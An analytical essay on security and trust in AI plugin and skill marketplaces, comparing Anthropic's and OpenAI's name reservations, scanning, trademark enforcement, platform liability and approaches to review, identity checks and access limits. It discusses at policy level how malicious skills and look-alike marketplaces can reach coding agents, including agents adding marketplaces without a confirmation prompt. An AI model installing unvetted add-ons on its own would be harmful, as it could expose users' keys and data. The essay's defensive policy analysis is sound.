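A rule enforced by software can protect people who never read a label. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists 16 marketplace names that only Anthropic may use, such as "claude-plugins-official" and "healthcare". Claude Code also blocks imitations such as "official-claude-plugins". It checks the names every time it loads a marketplace, so a marketplace that already used a name stops working once Anthropic reserves it.

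This protection covers Anthropic's names but not those of other companies. A stranger could name a marketplace after a well-known bank, and a marketplace with a neutral name can still contain malicious plugins.

According to Anthropic, when a user installs a plugin from a new marketplace during a Claude Code session, Claude Code shows the marketplace's source and a confirmation prompt. The equivalent command outside a session adds the marketplace without a prompt. That command is convenient for setup scripts, but a coding agent with permission to run commands could use it too.

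Companies can impose stricter rules on their employees by having an administrator restrict Claude Code to an approved list of marketplaces. GitHub (2026) introduced the same control for Copilot in June, as a public preview. Individual users have no administrator and have to judge each marketplace themselves.

Anthropic also scans skills and plugins that employees of its Enterprise customers upload. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan is on by default for organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Claude reads the files and gives a result, usually in a minute or two. Skills that pass install normally, skills that get a warning show a banner that the user must acknowledge, and skills that fail are blocked.

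The scan doesn't cover MCP servers or skills that were in the organisation before scanning began. It also doesn't run for customers who manage their own encryption keys, forbid Anthropic from retaining data or use its configuration for US health records, although these customers probably have the most sensitive files. Where the option is available, an administrator can allow a blocked version, which removes the banner for everyone with access to it. Employees who install that version later won't know that the scan had blocked it.

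Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists a developer's signature among the steps for submitting a plugin. Each could require one for its own directory and make its own program refuse unsigned plugins, but could not impose this on other companies' software. For example, Anthropic can sign its Claude Code extension, but only Cursor could have made its editor reject the tampered copy.

### When others use the name

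A provider can invoke its trademark against a site it does not control. Anthropic's *Trademark Guidelines* allow people to use the company's names only in material it has approved beforehand, and never in a way that implies endorsement. OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* bar "GPT" from the names of apps, products and companies. They also bar model names from app titles because of concern that this "confuses end users", which is close to the concern about trust spillover.

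These companies may not be able to enforce everything in their guidelines. Gerben Law's *“GPT” Too Generic for Trademark Protection, Says USPTO* reports that the US trademark office refused to register "GPT" because it names a whole category of software. No company can own a generic term, but a *descriptive* term, which tells buyers something about the product, can become a trademark once the public associates it with one company.

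Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *ChatGPT Held Merely Descriptive but Nevertheless Registrable as a Mark* reports that the board that hears appeals from that office considered the name "ChatGPT" in March 2026 and found it descriptive. The board still let OpenAI's application proceed because the office had accepted evidence that the public already linked the name to OpenAI, including ChatGPT's more than 100 million active users in its first two months. OpenAI therefore has a much better case against an unofficial app called "ChatGPT" than against one called "PDF GPT".

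Trademark law also generally allows people to refer truthfully to a product by name. A developer can advertise a release-notes skill "for Claude" if nothing suggests that Anthropic made or approved it, even though Anthropic's guidelines are worded more broadly. Providers therefore can't use trademark law to remove every add-on that benefits from their name, and they shouldn't be able to, because users need to know what an add-on works with.

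Formal trademark disputes are too slow to stop malware. OpenAI's *Notice of Opposition* (2025) asked the same board to refuse another party's application. A successful opposition blocks the registration, but the board can't order anyone to stop using a name. A complaint to the marketplace or hosting company is much quicker, and it doesn't need to mention trademarks if the software steals passwords. Microsoft removed the fake Clawdbot extension after fewer than 100 installations.

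Even a quick removal may leave copies on users' computers. A provider has more control over add-ons from its own directory. When a developer withdraws a plugin from Anthropic's directory, existing users stop getting updates and may lose their copies. Anthropic has no such control over a skill that someone copied from a forum.

Enforcement can also hurt honest projects. Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces "Clawdbot" to Rebrand as "Moltbot"* argues that Anthropic had to object to a popular project whose name sounded like "Claude", because a company that tolerates such names risks losing its rights. The developer had checked whether anyone had registered "Clawdbot" but missed the similarity in sound. Secure Your Trademark works in trademark services, so it has a reason to stress the risk of losing rights.

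A provider that requires a project to change its name could ask marketplaces to reserve the old name so that imitators can't take it, and to direct searches for it to the renamed project.

### Who pays when trust is misplaced

Suppose a malicious version of the release-notes skill steals a user's keys, and a thief uses them to run up a large bill. The thief owes the user compensation but will be hard to find, so the user looks for someone else to pay.

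OpenAI's users accept outside apps at their own risk and agree to add only those they know and trust. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* make the developer "solely responsible" for the app and require the developer to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims over it. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to the developer to $100. Anthropic requires similar indemnity and accepts no obligation to monitor what developers list.

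Most of this burden falls on honest developers, since someone who publishes malware under a stolen account will never bear it. Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 developers and analysed 27 of the interviews for *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*. Developers felt that Amazon and Google had pushed the risk onto them while giving them little support. They described the approval process as arbitrary and inconsistent, and thought that contacts inside the companies could influence it. Several had found ways to reduce how much of their app the reviewers checked.

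Many interviewees had also reused other privacy policies, and nearly all the hobbyists had earned nothing. One professional's monthly payments from Amazon's reward scheme had fallen from a peak of nearly 30,000 to little more than 1,000. People who earn so little from an app have little reason to spend weeks on its security, whatever their contract requires. The interviews covered voice apps and can't show how common these practices are. But AI developers may face similar economics, since OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell subscriptions or digital goods.

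#### Section 230 and Diep v. Apple

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims that would treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. The plaintiffs in *Diep v. Apple* (2024) had downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's app store, believing it was a version of Toast Wallet, a genuine cryptocurrency wallet. They said Toast Plus was a fraud that cost them their cryptocurrency.

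The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled that Section 230 protected Apple against claims over its decision to list the app. It found that Section 230 didn't cover claims over Apple's own statements that its store was safe, because Apple was the source of that information. Those claims still failed because the plaintiffs hadn't described the alleged deception in enough detail. The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts.

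The same reasoning would probably protect Anthropic from a claim that it should never have listed a malicious plugin. A claim based on the word "Verified" would be different, because that label is Anthropic's own statement. Anthropic could answer that it tells users the label "isn't a security audit". Its 2025 description of the connector directory as "a trusted place" would help a plaintiff more.

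This gives providers a reason to say little about safety, because the less they say, the less they can be accused of misleading users, even if users then assume the best. A badge that states exactly what the provider checked reduces that problem, since an accurate statement is hard to call deceptive. Section 230 may not protect in-chat suggestions, because it covers information from others, and Claude's recommendation of a connector may count as Anthropic's own.

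#### Duties of platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) also protects a company that hosts other people's content, but the company can lose this protection if it learns of something illegal and doesn't act quickly. One exception closely matches the problem of spillover. A marketplace where consumers buy from traders can't use this protection against consumer-law claims if it presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace supplied it or controlled the supplier.

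A design that makes a third party's paid plugin look like part of the assistant could therefore expose the provider to a claim. It is less clear whether a directory of mostly free add-ons counts as such a marketplace. If it does, the company running it must also collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents, and show buyers some of these details, unless the company is small.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It has a similar exception for marketplaces that appear to be the supplier. It covers harm such as injury and the destruction of personal data, but a privacy breach or purely financial loss isn't enough on its own. Free open-source software developed outside any business is exempt, which would exclude many skills. The user with the large bill would probably have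 to rely on other laws.

### Reviewing everything centrally

Providers already combine central review, identity checks and limits on access. People disagree about which of these to rely on when money, time or developers' patience is limited.

The best argument for central review is based on what users believe. If many people assume that Anthropic has checked everything in its menu, Anthropic can either correct them or do the checking. The experiments on labels suggest that correcting them is difficult, and agents rarely look for evidence they aren't shown. A provider can also see patterns that one user can't, such as 300 near-identical skills from one account.

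Cost is a weaker objection to reviewing every skill than it seems. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills. At half an hour each, reading them all once would take about 119,000 hours, or a year's work for 66 people. Fully reading four new versions of each skill every year would take about 265 people. A company the size of Google could afford this, but a volunteer project couldn't.

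Accuracy is the bigger problem, because a reviewer who spends half an hour on an add-on can misjudge its English instructions, and its server can change the next day. Approval may also lead more people to install risky add-ons. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people install unreviewed add-ons with a 4% chance of harm, and 40 are harmed. Review cuts the chance to 2%, but 2,500 people now install because of the approval badge, and 50 are harmed. The extra users also get useful software, but a provider that measures only the share of bad add-ons would miss the increase in victims.

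Review also delays good changes. OpenAI warns developers that scans of skills can take up to two hours, and a human decision can take longer. A fix for a security flaw waits in the same queue as a new feature. Anthropic doesn't charge for listing and allows one appeal against each decision, which helps small developers. But preparing a privacy policy, a test account and a demonstration video is proportionately more work for a hobbyist than for GitHub.

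Central review is hard to enforce on an open format. People can copy a skill's folder from anywhere into Claude Code, and an author whom Anthropic rejects can publish the same folder on ClawHub. If Claude Code refused all outside skills, Anthropic would gain control but lose much of the format's appeal, and users could move to another agent that accepts the same folders.

Such a refusal could also raise competition concerns, because the company would be judging its rivals' software. OpenAI's guidelines already ask plugins to offer something its products don't already do, so a plugin that improves on a built-in feature might fail review for a reason unrelated to safety. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that had been posing as Claude Code to gain access. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the programming framework Ruby on Rails, called Anthropic's recent moves "customer hostile".

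In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), a US appeals court accepted security and privacy as valid reasons for Apple's restrictions on iPhone apps. The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) requires the large platforms it designates to allow other app stores, but lets them take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect their devices. In both the US and the EU, a provider's rules are easier to defend if they are specific and apply equally to its own add-ons.

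### Verifying identity and leaving the choice to users

Identity checks take less work than reading every version of an add-on, and they don't require the provider to predict how an agent will act on instructions written in English. They also let unpopular but harmless add-ons stay on sale. If a publisher turns out to be dishonest, the provider can ban the person instead of one disposable account, and victims can give the police a name.

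Critics point out that users rarely read publishers' names, as the Alexa and Chrome studies found, and that a verified name means little if nobody has heard of it. Showing the name therefore won't make people choose wisely. The objection is weaker against bans on verified publishers, which work even if no user looks at the label. With verification, the attackers who uploaded hundreds of skills to ClawHub would have had to find many people willing to lend their identities.

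Identity checks can't prevent attacks that use an honest developer's stolen credentials, as happened with Nx Console. They also deter some honest developers, including those who publish anonymously because their employer or government would object. OpenAI says developers may have to pay small fees for verification. A provider could require confirmed identity only when an add-on becomes popular or its developer requests sensitive access, much as Google lets hobbyists share Android apps with a limited number of devices.

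"Verified" means different things on different platforms. On OpenAI's platform, it means that the company knows who the developer is; on an Anthropic connector, that reviewers tested the tools; and on Open VSX, that the publishing account belongs to the right namespace. A user who learns the meaning on one site will misunderstand it on the others. Labels such as "identity confirmed" and "tools tested" would be clearer, and a provider could adopt them without changing its checks.

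Identity checks work with open formats only if the result stays attached to the file. OpenAI shows its confirmation only in its own directory, so someone who finds the same skill on skills.sh won't see it. The MCP Registry's domain check is easier to reuse because any marketplace can read the namespace. Competition law is less of an obstacle to identity checks than to central review, because a provider that asks everyone for the same proof has little opportunity to favour its own products.

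### Limiting what any add-on can do

Limiting an add-on's access is the only one of the three approaches that protects users who misunderstand every label. The limit applies regardless of who wrote the add-on or whether the author later sells it. If the release-notes skill can read only one project folder and contact only one repository, a malicious update can't collect the user's browser passwords.

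Anthropic requires each connector tool to have a label showing whether it only reads data or can also change or delete it, and rejects tools that mix the two. Claude always asks before using a tool marked as destructive, but it can run tools marked as read-only without asking each time.

Developers supply these marks, so a dishonest developer could mislabel a tool unless the review catches it. Even a tool accurately labeled as read-only can leak data. For example, when Claude sends a search to an outside note-taking service, the search may contain private information.

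OpenAI's directory doesn't accept plugins with hooks, which run commands automatically, but users can install these plugins by hand. This keeps a risky feature out of the place where inexperienced users are most likely to browse, while leaving it available to people who look for it. A user could still follow a malicious guide to installing such a plugin, so the program should also show a warning during manual installation.

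The provider's engineers do most of the work, building the limits once instead of reviewing each new version. This approach is the easiest on small developers because their add-ons don't wait in a queue and their skills are treated the same as a large company's. Open formats remain open, but each program has to enforce its own limits. Wang and colleagues found that existing agents do this unevenly, so a skill that is harmless in one agent may be dangerous in another.

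Useful add-ons often need broad access. A skill that tidies a whole computer can't work in one folder, and if the program asks about every file, users will soon approve everything. So providers would have to limit these prompts to actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data to a new address or deleting files. They would also have to apply the same limits to their own add-ons, or competitors could complain that safety rules make outside products worse.

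Users could also place too much trust in the limits. Someone who reads that a skill runs in a closed environment may paste a password into it, which the skill could then send through a connection the user has allowed. Limits in Claude don't affect a separate wrapper app, which receives whatever people type into it, or a claude.ai page that persuades a visitor to download malware.
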